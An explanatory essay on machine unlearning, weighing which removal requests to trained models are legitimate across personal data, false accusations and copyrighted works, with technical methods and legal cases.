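# What counts as a legitimate target for removal from a trained model

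## What it means to remove something from a trained model

A removal request is a demand that the owner of an artificial intelligence (AI) model make the model stop holding or producing something, called the target. The request may come from a private person about an address, a novelist about a novel, or a government about the steps for making a nerve agent. The model owner is the company or group that trains the model and controls its release. Researchers call the work of meeting these requests machine unlearning. Much of it began with Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Liu (2024) observes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that the drafters of this right did not have machine learning in mind. A company can easily erase someone's data from a customer database by deleting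 a row, but a trained model has no rows to delete.

Which requests an owner ought to honor therefore depends in part on what an owner can do to a model at all.

### How a model holds a fact

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The formula contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds in text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across an enormous collection of documents. The finished model consists only of the formula and its parameters, so the owner doesn't need the documents to run it.

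Suppose a model is trained on a document containing the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", an invented example from *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). Training adjusts many parameters so that the right digits become more likely after the words "Susan's phone number is". Every other sentence in the training data adjusts the same parameters, including sentences about other Susans and other phone numbers. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that an attempt to change one fact can disturb others because facts share their parameters with unrelated material. Some passages still affect the parameters strongly enough that the model can reproduce them nearly word for word, which researchers call memorization.

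*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested the common description of a model as a store of facts. The researchers followed 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, through the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose intermediate versions are public. They asked for each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If a single stored fact served every format, a model that could supply the fact in one format should also supply it in any other format it could already handle. This prediction failed in 47.9 percent of the cases that could test it. The researchers then searched other models for small sets of components that mattered to one fact in one format. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29 to 89 percent on average, and accuracy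 elsewhere by no more than 8 percent. An owner who makes a model fail on "What is Susan's number?" may therefore leave it able to confirm the number when someone else proposes it.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), however, report some evidence for selective removal in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They searched seven models for single neurons, or small computing units, that respond to one particular person or place. When they reversed the activity of one such neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, the model's score for recall about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found a similarly selective loss for 131 of 200 well-known names. Results in the other models were weaker. Even the best results are less useful for removal requests than they seem, because the neuron seems to give access to facts that may be stored elsewhere. The clearest effects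 also concern famous names, while people who want a phone number removed are usually obscure.

An ordinary language model mixes its facts and its command of language in the same parameters, but engineers could also build models differently. *Co-LMLM* (2026) belongs to a line of work on "limited memory" language models, which look facts up in an outside database instead of absorbing them into their parameters. In such a design, Susan's number could again be a row in that database.

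### Three kinds of target

Bogen and colleagues distinguish targets by how they relate to the training data. Observed information is anything fed to the model during training, such as a set of documents, a single document, or ten digits within a sentence. Latent information is what a model can produce by combining or generalizing from its data, although no document stated it. If one text mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model may infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Higher-order concepts, the category furthest from the data, include subjects such as Spider-Man, notions such as toxicity, and abilities such as mathematical reasoning. They admit that no one can say exactly where complicated latent information becomes a concept.

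An owner can search a dataset for observed information and delete it, but cannot do the same with a concept until someone has decided where the concept ends. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", gives examples. If a model must lose the fact that Paris is the capital of France, may it still output that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? Does a request to forget Stephen King cover his biography, his novels, or film critics' discussions of the adaptations? The answers are not in any training set, so someone has to choose them.

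A model can also keep an ability it learned from observed documents. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions that another company's model wrote. The developer's model gets better at mathematics in general. Later the developer makes it refuse every question in that set, but it keeps the improved ability, which was probably what the other company minded losing.

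### Four means of getting something out

The earliest remedy is data filtering, which leaves material out before training starts. The owner searches the dataset for 555-123-4567 and deletes every line that contains it. This misses any copy in a different format, such as a page that prints the number as "(555) 123 4567", if the search looks only for the exact string. Filtering also comes too late for Susan if she discovers her number in a model that is already on the market.

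In that case the owner can retrain from scratch, which means discarding the model, taking the target out of the data and training a new model on what is left. Researchers treat this as the standard against which to judge everything else, and they have a formal definition for it. Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the data the model is meant to lose) and R the retain set, which is everything in D except F. Train(D) is the model that training on D yields. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data give different parameters, and Train(D) stands for a whole distribution of possible models. A procedure U, which takes a trained model and a forget set and returns a new model, achieves exact unlearning if, for every set T of possible models,

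Pr[ U(Train(D), F) ∈ T ] = Pr[ Train(R) ∈ T ].

*Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that, in exact unlearning, the unlearning procedure must be as likely to produce any given model as training without the forget set. A looser version lets the two probabilities differ by up to a factor of e^ε plus a margin δ. Setting both ε and δ to zero gives the exact version.

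For neural networks, the only known way to meet the exact standard is to retrain all or part of the model from scratch, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a competition between unlearning methods. Retraining only part of the model is possible if the owner planned for it. Liu describes a scheme that splits the data into N separate piles, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. If Susan asks for her sentence to be removed, the owner retrains only the model whose pile held it, which takes roughly one Nth of the computation. However, much of a large model's quality comes from training on all the data together, and an owner cannot apply the scheme to an existing model. Liu's other suggestion is probably more practical. The owner collects requests and satisfies them all at the next scheduled retraining, perhaps once a year.

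The definition compares one model with another and does not guarantee anything about outputs. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model may still generate a phone number after its owner has deleted every appearance of it, because the model has learned the format from other phone numbers. This will be rare if all ten digits are unpredictable. It will be less rare if other pages reveal the first six, as they might for an office whose numbers all start the same way, because only ten thousand possibilities then remain. The new model may also answer with a wrong number that belongs to someone else.

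The more common reason a model still produces deleted text is that the text remains in the training data in another form. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, prompted them with the first 25 tokens of training documents, and collected the passages whose next 25 tokens the model completed exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the passages word for word. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments were still in the data, and some passages followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen it. When the team also deleted text that partly overlapped with the passages, the figure fell to about 1 percent, so most of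 the failure came from deleting only exact copies. However, deleting partial matches also removes more text that nobody asked to remove.

Retraining a large model costs so much that most research goes into the third means, approximate unlearning: altering the trained model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the target. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain the basic method in *SoK*, a survey of the field. It runs training backwards on the forget set while running it forwards on the retain set, by making the following quantity as small as possible:

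L = E_F[ log p(y | x) ] + λ · L_R.

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to a continuation y after a prompt x, and E_F averages over the forget set. For Susan, x is "Susan's phone number is" and y is the ten digits, so the first term shrinks as the digits become less probable. L_R is the ordinary training error on the retain set, and λ sets how much that error counts. The second term is there because the logarithm in the first has no lower bound, and a program that keeps lowering it will damage the model's other abilities. Later variants slow this damage.

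It is uncertain how this affects the number inside the model. Ren and colleagues class the method as one intended for removal, meaning that it aims to end the influence of chosen training data on the parameters. They add that recent findings suggest many such methods work more like suppression.

The fourth means, suppression, makes a model or the product around it unlikely to output something the model may still hold. Owners can train the model further to reply "I don't know" to questions about Susan, or they can leave the parameters alone and put a filter between the model and the user. Microsoft and GitHub added a filter to Copilot, a programming assistant that sometimes reproduced other people's published code. The filter blocks exact matches with public code, and they left the underlying model unchanged. A filter for Susan's number would block any answer containing its ten digits, so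 the owner would have to keep a copy of the number. The filter can also miss the digits if a user asks for them spelled out in French. And it protects nobody once the owner has released an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because whoever runs the model decides whether to use a filter.

Much published work on "unlearning" is suppression by this standard. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for methods tested against a retrained model. The distinction also matters for testing. A model that refuses every question about Susan will pass a test that counts refusals, but a properly retrained model might fail it if Susan's number also appears on a page she was happy to leave in the training data.

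### Deleting, blocking and forgetting

The distinction between removal and suppression is older than language models. Floridi (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, distinguishes deleting information, which makes it unavailable, from blocking it, which makes it inaccessible while it continues to exist. His example of deletion is the British data regulator's order to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to delete the data it held. His example of blocking is the 2014 case of Mario Costeja González, in which the European Union's highest court required Google to stop showing certain pages about González's past finances in its search results. Under this remedy, which lawyers call delisting, the page stays online but no longer appears in searches for the person's name, at least in the region where the ruling applies. Blocking takes little effort and is easy to reverse, but a determined person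 can get around it.

Floridi saw three established options for the owner of a trained model: destroy it, which is often too drastic; retrain it, which is expensive; or block its output, which may not work. He hoped that approximate unlearning would mature into a fourth, and thought the choice should depend on how important it is to remove the information rather than just make it inaccessible.

In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) draw on the philosophy of human forgetting to distinguish three modes: never knowing something (or forgetting it so completely that one might never have known it), knowing it and then forgetting it imperfectly, and knowing it but choosing not to act on it. Filtering and retraining belong to the first mode, approximate unlearning to the second and suppression to the third. They regard suppression as the weakest and say it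 can fail the person concerned even when it works. Their analogy is a state that records its citizens' movements and promises never to use the records. A citizen can believe the promise and still object that the state should not have the records.

The analogy explains why someone might reasonably refuse a filter, but it doesn't show which mode serves a given person best, because the ranking is based on what stays in the parameters. The order may change if the modes are ranked by what a stranger can get out of the model. For example, a retrained model can give out Susan's number from a page the search missed, while a filter would have blocked it.

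Floridi and Aslam's team both appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can". Floridi uses it to argue that no law should demand an operation that nobody can perform. Aslam and colleagues reply, in effect, that owners can do more than they admit. Before releasing version 2.0 of its image generator Stable Diffusion, Stability AI removed explicit pictures from the training data and trained from scratch, though it left in the work of artists who had asked to be taken out. The example shows that a company can retrain when it wants the result, but not that it could retrain for each of several thousand people writing in on different days. For them, the yearly batch is the more realistic demand. Aslam and colleagues would put the burden of argument on the owner, who should say publicly which mode it is aiming at and, if it chose a weaker one, why the stronger one was not worth its cost.

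### The grounds of a request

Susan objects because the information is about her, whereas an author objects because the text is their own work, whatever it is about. Other requests are based on danger, when a model could help someone build a weapon; on abuse, when it can produce sexual images of real people or of children; or on falsity, when, for example, it repeats an invented accusation of fraud. The targets tend to differ as well, since people like Susan and authors can often point to documents, while requests based on danger or abuse mostly concern the model's abilities. The requests also call for different standards of success. Liu separates requests to take back access to data, which may need proof that the data's influence is gone, from requests to correct a model, where people will often accept a result that is good enough in practice.

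An opposing view to all five is that knowledge should stay in the model and owners should control what comes out. Bogen and colleagues make much of the case for this view. They think the people making requests often really care about outputs. They warn policymakers against hoping for a model that can do "everything but X", because the ability to generalize that makes a model useful also lets it reconstruct what an owner removed. A model that has learned high-school chemistry has the knowledge to work out the formulas of some poisons, and a user can paste a deleted document back into the conversation. But they expect filters to remain imperfect too, and they allow that removing illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, from the training data may be necessary even though it is not enough.

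## Personal data: the claim of the person described

Susan's grounds for having her phone number removed are that it is about her and that she objects. People who think this is enough would not ask her to show that a stranger has called her, or that the number was ever secret. They hold that people have a say in whether a company trains a model on facts about them, so the company must justify keeping the number even if Susan gives no reason for wanting it removed.

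Nearly everything people write is about someone. A bad review is about a plumber, and a memoir may be about the author's former husband. If an objection were always enough to justify removal, each man could have the text about him removed from every model. Defenders of the view therefore need to explain why a person's objection should be enough for some descriptions but not others.

### Control, context and forgetting

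The usual argument for removing personal data appeals to control. *Forget Me Not*, a 2026 law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, bases deletion rights on autonomy, dignity and control over one's information, and on the idea that old digital traces should not define a person forever. It argues that if someone's data still shapes what a model generates, even indirectly, that person has lost some control over how others see them. This seems too strict. Susan's sentence helped teach the model that American phone numbers have ten digits, and it is hard to see what she loses by that. She has a better claim to control anything that can be linked to her.

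Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offers a narrower test. In *Privacy in Context* (2010) she argues that every social setting has norms about who may pass what information to whom, and on what terms. She calls respect for those norms contextual integrity. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. The norms also cover information that isn't secret. Susan may have put her number on a school's list for parents, which hundreds of people can read, and still object when a model gives it to any stranger who types her name. The plumber has a weaker case, because the reviewer was writing for people who need a plumber, and a model that repeats the review to them serves the same purpose.

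The test works less well where people disagree about the norm. A model owner can argue that people who post on the open web have known for decades that search engines copy their words, and that training is the same kind of copying. Nissenbaum's method favors the established norm unless a new practice serves the purposes of the setting better, but the model owner and the person described disagree about which norm was established.

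Neither argument easily covers facts that are true and were once properly public, but Rima Basu's "The Importance of Forgetting" (2022) addresses them. As Aslam and colleagues summarize it, people can have a moral duty to forget something when remembering it would unjustly fix another person's identity or social standing. For this reason, courts expunge juvenile arrest records and friends let memories of each other's past bad behavior fade. Aslam and colleagues add that deliberate forgetting is probably easier to engineer in machines than in people, so the duty may be stronger for those who build the machines. Basu's argument does little to help Susan, since a phone number doesn't fix anyone's identity, but it would help a forty-year-old whom a chatbot still describes as a shoplifter.

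### Erasure in European and Californian law

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges a company to erase personal data on any of six grounds:

- the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
- the person withdraws the consent on which the company relied;
- the person objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue;
- the company processed the data unlawfully;
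- another law requires erasure;
- the company collected the data while offering an online service to a child.

Susan cannot withdraw consent, because nobody asked for it before copying her number from the web. She would have to object or show that the copying was unlawful. Under Article 21, she must base her objection on her particular situation, and the company can defeat it by showing compelling grounds of its own. An objection is sufficient by itself only when the data is used for direct marketing.

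Under Article 17(3), the right to erasure does not apply where a company needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, or legal claims. Nor does it apply to archiving in the public interest, research or statistics if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it.

Unlearning researchers often assume that Article 17 applies to trained models as well as training data. Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers still debate this, and that it would be extreme to read the article as requiring a whole model to be deleted for one person, since the model also depends on data about thousands of others.

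California's deletion right (Civil Code section 1798.105) is narrower. It covers only personal information that a business collected from the consumer, and the state's definition of personal information excludes much of what is lawfully public. Susan could make a company delete what she typed into its chatbot, but probably not a number the company copied from a website.

### The *Google Spain* test

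*Google Spain* (2014) predates the GDPR but still shapes how regulators weigh requests to remove personal data. In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two official notices that the state would auction Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. Twelve years later the notices still came up in searches for his name. The Spanish regulator refused to act against the newspaper, which had printed them lawfully, but ordered Google to drop the links.

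The EU's highest court agreed. It reasoned that a search for a name gives any internet user a profile of that person, which a single newspaper page does not. A search company must therefore drop results that are "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant", even if the original publication was lawful and the person cannot prove harm. As a rule, the person's right to removal outweighs both the company's profits and the public's interest in finding the page by that name, but the public's interest may prevail when the person plays a role in public life.

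In November 2014 Europe's data protection regulators drew up thirteen criteria for applying the ruling, none of them decisive alone. They include whether the person has a public role, how old the person was at the time, whether the information is accurate, how old it is, whether it is sensitive (as facts about health or sexuality are), and whether a journalist published it.

The court's worry about profiles applies even more to a chatbot's answer to "Who is Mario Costeja González?" than to a list of links, because the chatbot writes the profile itself. However, the court ordered only delisting. By analogy, someone in his position can ask a model's owner to stop the model from giving outdated facts in response to his name. The ruling gives much less support to a demand that those facts be removed from the parameters. His case also shows that a fact's status can change. His debts are now a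 standard example in privacy law, and it would be hard to remove them from a model without also removing its knowledge of the case.

### Dorian and the deleted posts

Aslam and colleagues invent a case about as favorable to the requester as possible. Anonymous posts on web forums falsely accuse a man called Dorian of fraud. The accusations spread no further, and the posts later disappear from the web, but a copy has already entered a language model's training data. Because Dorian's name is unique, training strongly associates it with the accusations, and the model brings them up even when a user asks about something else. He wants only that association removed, and the model can still describe him as an innovative entrepreneur and a skilled gardener.

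Most of the delisting criteria favor Dorian, because the information is false, alleges a crime, and does not come from a journalist. His public role counts against him, since customers and investors would have a good reason to know about a real fraud. His case therefore depends on the posts being false, which the model owner cannot tell from the posts alone. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the EU's highest court dealt with the same problem for search engines. It held that a person who calls a result false must supply the evidence that can reasonably be expected of them, but does not need a court judgment first. Dorian could show that the posts are gone and that no prosecutor ever charged him. His word alone would not be enough, because a real fraudster could also deny the allegation.

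Removal is also unusually feasible here. The target is observed information with a unique name attached, so the model's owner can find the posts by searching the training data and leave them out at the next scheduled retraining. Until then the owner has only weaker means. Aslam and colleagues think Dorian would expect complete removal, and they doubt that approximate unlearning can promise it. They argue against suppression by comparing it to a state that records its citizens' movements. That comparison fits Dorian less well than Susan, because the citizens object to the state having true information about them, whereas Dorian suffers when somebody reads a false accusation. A reliable filter would give him most of what he needs, provided the model is not open-weight.

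### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the invented murders

A model can also generate an accusation against someone who was never accused in any document. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him, it described him as a convicted murderer, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by noyb, a privacy organization in Vienna that took up his case. Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reports that ChatGPT said he had killed two of his children and tried to kill a third. The response also gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, which would make the story more convincing to anyone who knew him slightly.

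noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator in March 2025, relying on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. It asked for an order that OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to stop producing inaccurate results. OpenAI replied, as Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* reports, that the answer came from an earlier version, and that newer versions search the web, which makes such errors "less likely". The Irish regulator has since taken over the case as lead authority. In late November 2026, a year and eight months after the filing, noyb still listed it as pending.

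If no document accused Holmen of murder, the forget set for his request is empty, and the unaltered model already meets the standard of exact unlearning. The owner could delete the pages that mention his children and his town, but the next model might produce another false claim about him. Removal is therefore the wrong remedy for Holmen, though his grievance is as serious as Dorian's. He can sensibly ask for a change in the model's behavior, such as declining to describe private people about whom it has no reliable source.

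Others complained before him. Lukasz Olejnik, a Polish security researcher, complained to his country's regulator about invented details of his biography, and noyb filed an accuracy complaint in Austria in April 2024, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

### What an objection achieves

One closed complaint shows what a person can currently get. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns someone in the Netherlands who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for all the personal data it had used in training. OpenAI eventually explained that its training data is not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about someone. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. When the complainant also objected to training, OpenAI promised to filter their verified personal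 data out of future training runs. The regulator asked the complainant whether this was satisfactory, received no reply, and deemed the complaint withdrawn.

The objection therefore led to data filtering for the next model but no change to the current one. Filtering is a real help to someone with a distinctive email address, but it does little for someone whose life is described in what other people have written. Nearly two years after the first request, the complainant's silence is poor evidence that they are satisfied.

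In September 2026 the same regulator, the Data Protection Commission, published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a review of its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. The review describes voluntary talks with companies before they launch products in Europe. It has a chapter on the right to object but none on erasure, which suits supervision that takes place before there is a finished model to erase anything from.

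In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It would let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" under the GDPR to train and run AI on personal data without consent. In return, as the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note* (2026) explains, people would get an unconditional right to object. Susan would no longer have to give reasons for her objection, and the company could no longer refuse it by citing reasons of its own.

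The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the whole clause from its draft in spring 2026 and later restored it. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position the Council agreed on 21 October relies on the ordinary right to object in Article 21. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the organization's founder, Max Schrems, calls this a "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' profits would typically override privacy. Cornelißen reads the text more mildly, because legitimate interest has always required a company to weigh its interest against the person's, and still would. The milder reading fits the wording better. Even so, a clause written specially for AI may encourage regulators to decide in the company's favor, as the digital rights network EDRi (2026) warned about the Commission's version.

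The Council's text would also bar companies from deliberately collecting sensitive data, such as health records, for training. A company that finds such data anyway would have to delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, suppress it by keeping it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The text is not yet law. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only after that, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

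### Relatives, inferences, politicians and the dead

Suppose Susan's brother posts a photograph of nine relatives at an anniversary party, and the owner of an image model copies it into the training data. Susan objects, but her brother is proud of the picture. If they were arguing over the family website, one of them would have to lose. But the model's owner can drop the photograph from the training data or crop her out, and her brother still has it, so one person's objection should be enough. The case is even stronger for a child, since the delisting criteria tend to favour people who were minors at the time.

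Inferred health data is harder to deal with. Susan might mention on a cooking forum that she has given up certain foods, and on a running site that she has a clinic appointment every Tuesday. A model that connects the two could tell her employer what illness she probably has. Her complaint is hard to explain as a loss of control, because she published both facts herself. Contextual integrity explains it easily, because she told cooks and runners, and neither group was the audience for a diagnosis. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that information that indirectly reveals something sensitive deserves the same protection as an explicit statement. But the model's owner can't delete Susan's diagnosis from the training data, because it isn't stated there. The practical remedy is to train the model not to guess at private people's illnesses, whether or not the guess would be right.

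Politicians have a weaker claim than other people to the removal of information about their conduct in office, but nearly the same claim over everything else. Under the regulators' guidelines, information about a public figure's health or family should not normally appear in search results. A minister could reasonably ask a model owner to remove the name of a daughter's school, but not a vote or a conviction for bribery. The minister's claim over health information weakens when an illness stops them from working.

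The dead have no claim under the GDPR, which protects only living people and leaves protection of the dead to national law. Most of the reason for Basu's duty also disappears, because a dead person can no longer outgrow a reputation. Relatives may still have claims of their own. For example, if a model's output discloses that a man died of a hereditary disease, his children can object because it also reveals something about their own risk.

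### The objection from archives and free expression

Historians and journalists have reason to distrust these claims, since some of the people keenest to be forgotten have pasts that others need to know about. Investors are better off if they can easily find out that someone has committed fraud before. A memoirist's former husband may dislike what she wrote about him, but readers also have an interest in her account. The exceptions in Article 17(3) exist for these cases, and Aslam and colleagues ask how to stop powerful actors from using unlearning to create a kind of digital amnesia.

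Defenders of removal can answer that removing a conviction from a model leaves the court record and the newspaper report intact, and that a historian should be reading those anyway. This is a good answer as long as people still go to the records. It gets weaker as more people ask a chatbot first, because someone who never hears of a conviction has no reason to look it up.

The answer also relies too heavily on *Google Spain*. After a delisting, a search for the minister's name no longer finds the page, but a search for "bribery trial 2009" still does. A model from which the fact has been removed can't supply it in response to either query. The archivists' objection is therefore stronger against removal than against suppression tied to a name, although Aslam and colleagues rank removal as the better remedy for the person concerned.

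Whether the removal can be reversed hardly matters for Susan, because historians don't need to get her phone number from a chatbot. It does matter if a model's owner removes someone's juvenile arrest at their request and that person runs for parliament thirty years later. An owner that used a filter can lift it, but one that retrained the model without the arrest would have to put the record back into the training data and retrain.

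## Copyrighted works: the claim of the author

A novelist who asks a model owner to remove her novel objects because she wrote it and the owner copied it without asking. Her complaint differs from Susan's, since the novel may reveal nothing about its author, who wants strangers to read it.

Writers and musicians usually appeal to their livelihoods. In dozens of American lawsuits, copyright owners say that technology companies use their work to generate competing content that threatens their income, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in one of these cases, wrote of good research tools that "their builders earn the right to be paid accordingly". The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expected the copyright community to welcome that statement.

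These arguments support paying authors, which a model's owner can do without removing anything. The argument for removal needs a further premise, such as the view, common in continental Europe, that a work remains part of its author's personality after publication. French law even lets an author withdraw a published book if she compensates the publisher first. On this view, a novelist may refuse to let a model's owner use her work for the same reason she may refuse a film studio, whether or not refusing earns her anything.

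### Three complaints in one request

An author who says "Take my novel out" may be objecting that the company obtained its copy unlawfully, that it trained the model on the novel, or that the model gives the novel's text to users. Each can be true without the others. A company might download a pirated copy and never train on it, or buy a paperback, scan it and train on the scan. A model might reproduce a famous passage that it learned from reviews rather than from the book.

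Only an author's objection to the training itself calls for removal in the strict sense. If the complaint is about piracy, the model's owner can destroy the pirated file, pay damages and leave the model as it is. If the model recites the book, a filter or further training may be enough, while retraining without the book may fail because other pages in the training data quote it.

### What an author owns

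Copyright protects expression, the particular way an author puts something, but not the facts and ideas in a work or the author's style. Anyone may write about an orphan at a school for wizards, but they may not copy the sentences of *Harry Potter* or, beyond a certain point, its characters and the details of its plot. A biographer who spends ten years finding out where a general slept before a battle cannot stop a rival from repeating that fact.

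Much of what a model learns from a novel therefore doesn't belong to the novelist. The book may make the model slightly better at dialogue, the conventions of crime fiction and the street plan of Edinburgh, all of which anyone is free to use. Removing the book takes away a little of each. It can also prevent lawful uses of her actual sentences. Bogen and colleagues point out that no unlearning method can distinguish an infringing copy from a permitted parody, partly because the difference depends on how someone uses the output. The novelist's best reply is that she objects to one act of copying and does not claim to own English dialogue, which the model could have learned from books whose authors had agreed.

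### Why a program cannot apply "substantially similar"

American courts decide whether one work infringes another by asking whether the two are "substantially similar" in their expression. An owner who wants to block infringing outputs would need a program that computes a similarity score and rejects anything above a threshold. A program that counts matching words would flag a page copied word for word, but it would miss a close paraphrase, which may infringe. It would also flag a critic's quotation, which probably doesn't infringe.

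Pictures are harder. As Bogen and colleagues explain, whether copying a color scheme matters may depend on which work it comes from, and a method that blocks resemblance to one picture of Mickey Mouse may miss resemblance to another. The legal tests are subjective, and the answers change over time. The Mickey of the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* entered the American public domain in 2024, but Disney still owns later versions. A program would have to distinguish the 1928 Mickey from later versions that look very similar.

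The main example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, which let other people reuse a work on stated terms. Its training data contains no unlicensed copies of Disney's pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it includes personal photographs, such as snapshots from Disney World, in which the character appears. When a user asks for "Mickey Mouse", CommonCanvas draws a mouse that a court could find substantially similar to Disney's.

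If a model owner deleted every unlicensed Disney picture and retrained from scratch, the result would be roughly like CommonCanvas. To remove more, the owner would have to delete strangers' holiday photographs and perhaps pictures of other cartoon mice. A filter addresses the output more directly, but like the filter for Susan's phone number, it would have to store the material it blocks.

The example also shows why a company accused of copying would have a weak defense if it retrained its model without the plaintiff's picture and the new model drew much the same thing. Other people's copies or adaptations of the picture may still be in the data, so the result does not show that the picture was not the cause. A different drawing would not prove much for the plaintiff either, because two models trained on identical data can draw different pictures from the same prompt.

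### The American rulings on training

American law allows some copying without permission under a defense called fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. They favor "transformative" uses, which have a new purpose or character.

In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, applied the test to Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and had also bought and scanned printed ones. He treated the complaints about training and piracy separately, holding that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) draws this distinction in its headline. The three authors who sued had not claimed that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, reproduced their books, and Alsup wrote that they would have had a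 different case if it had.

Two days later another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, though on much narrower grounds. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing books, but these authors lost because they had offered almost no evidence of this. Each decision depended on the evidence before the judge, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* emphasizes, and neither binds other courts.

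The first appeals court to rule on AI training reached the opposite conclusion. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit in Philadelphia held that Ross Intelligence, a small company, had infringed copyright by using Westlaw's headnotes to build a search engine for lawyers. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points written by editors for Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters. Court opinions are free to copy, but the court found the editors' choices of what to include and how to word it creative enough to protect, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports. Ross never showed the headnotes to users. The court considered training only an intermediate step toward a competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at best".

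The ruling against Ross is the best American precedent for the complaint about training, because Ross lost even though its outputs contained none of the headnotes. It may not help a novelist much, since Ross copied a research tool to build another research tool, whereas a chatbot trained on a novel can also do unrelated tasks such as debugging software. The Third Circuit stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect other courts to test its reasoning soon.

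Some authors dislike the ruling. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. This objection is reasonable for headnotes, many of which closely follow a judge's own sentences, but much less so for novels. MediaPost's *AI Company Plans To Seek New Hearing In Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that Ross plans to seek another hearing. In early November, Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) still described the general question as unsettled.

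### What Anthropic had to destroy

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91 percent of them, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

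Under the agreement, Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries and the copies it made from them, unless another legal duty requires it to keep them as evidence. It does not have to delete, retrain or alter any model. The authors also kept their right to sue over Claude's outputs.

The settlement compensated authors for piracy, the complaint that survived Alsup's ruling. An author who wanted her novel out of Claude got only money, and whatever the novel had contributed to the parameters stayed there. The settlement did not offer removal, so the high rate of claims doesn't show that authors prefer money to removal.

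### Orders to destroy a model

A court or regulator can go further and order a company to destroy the model itself. Lawyers call this model destruction or algorithmic disgorgement. The best-known American examples come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, and none of them involved copyright. In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the Facebook data it had obtained by deception and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed to delete the face recognition models it had built from customers' photos. The FTC had accused it of misleading customers about face recognition and of keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

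These orders are meant to stop a company from keeping what it gained by breaking the law. If Everalbum had deleted only the photographs, it would have kept the models it had trained on them. A company that deletes pirated books after training on them could likewise keep what it gained from them.

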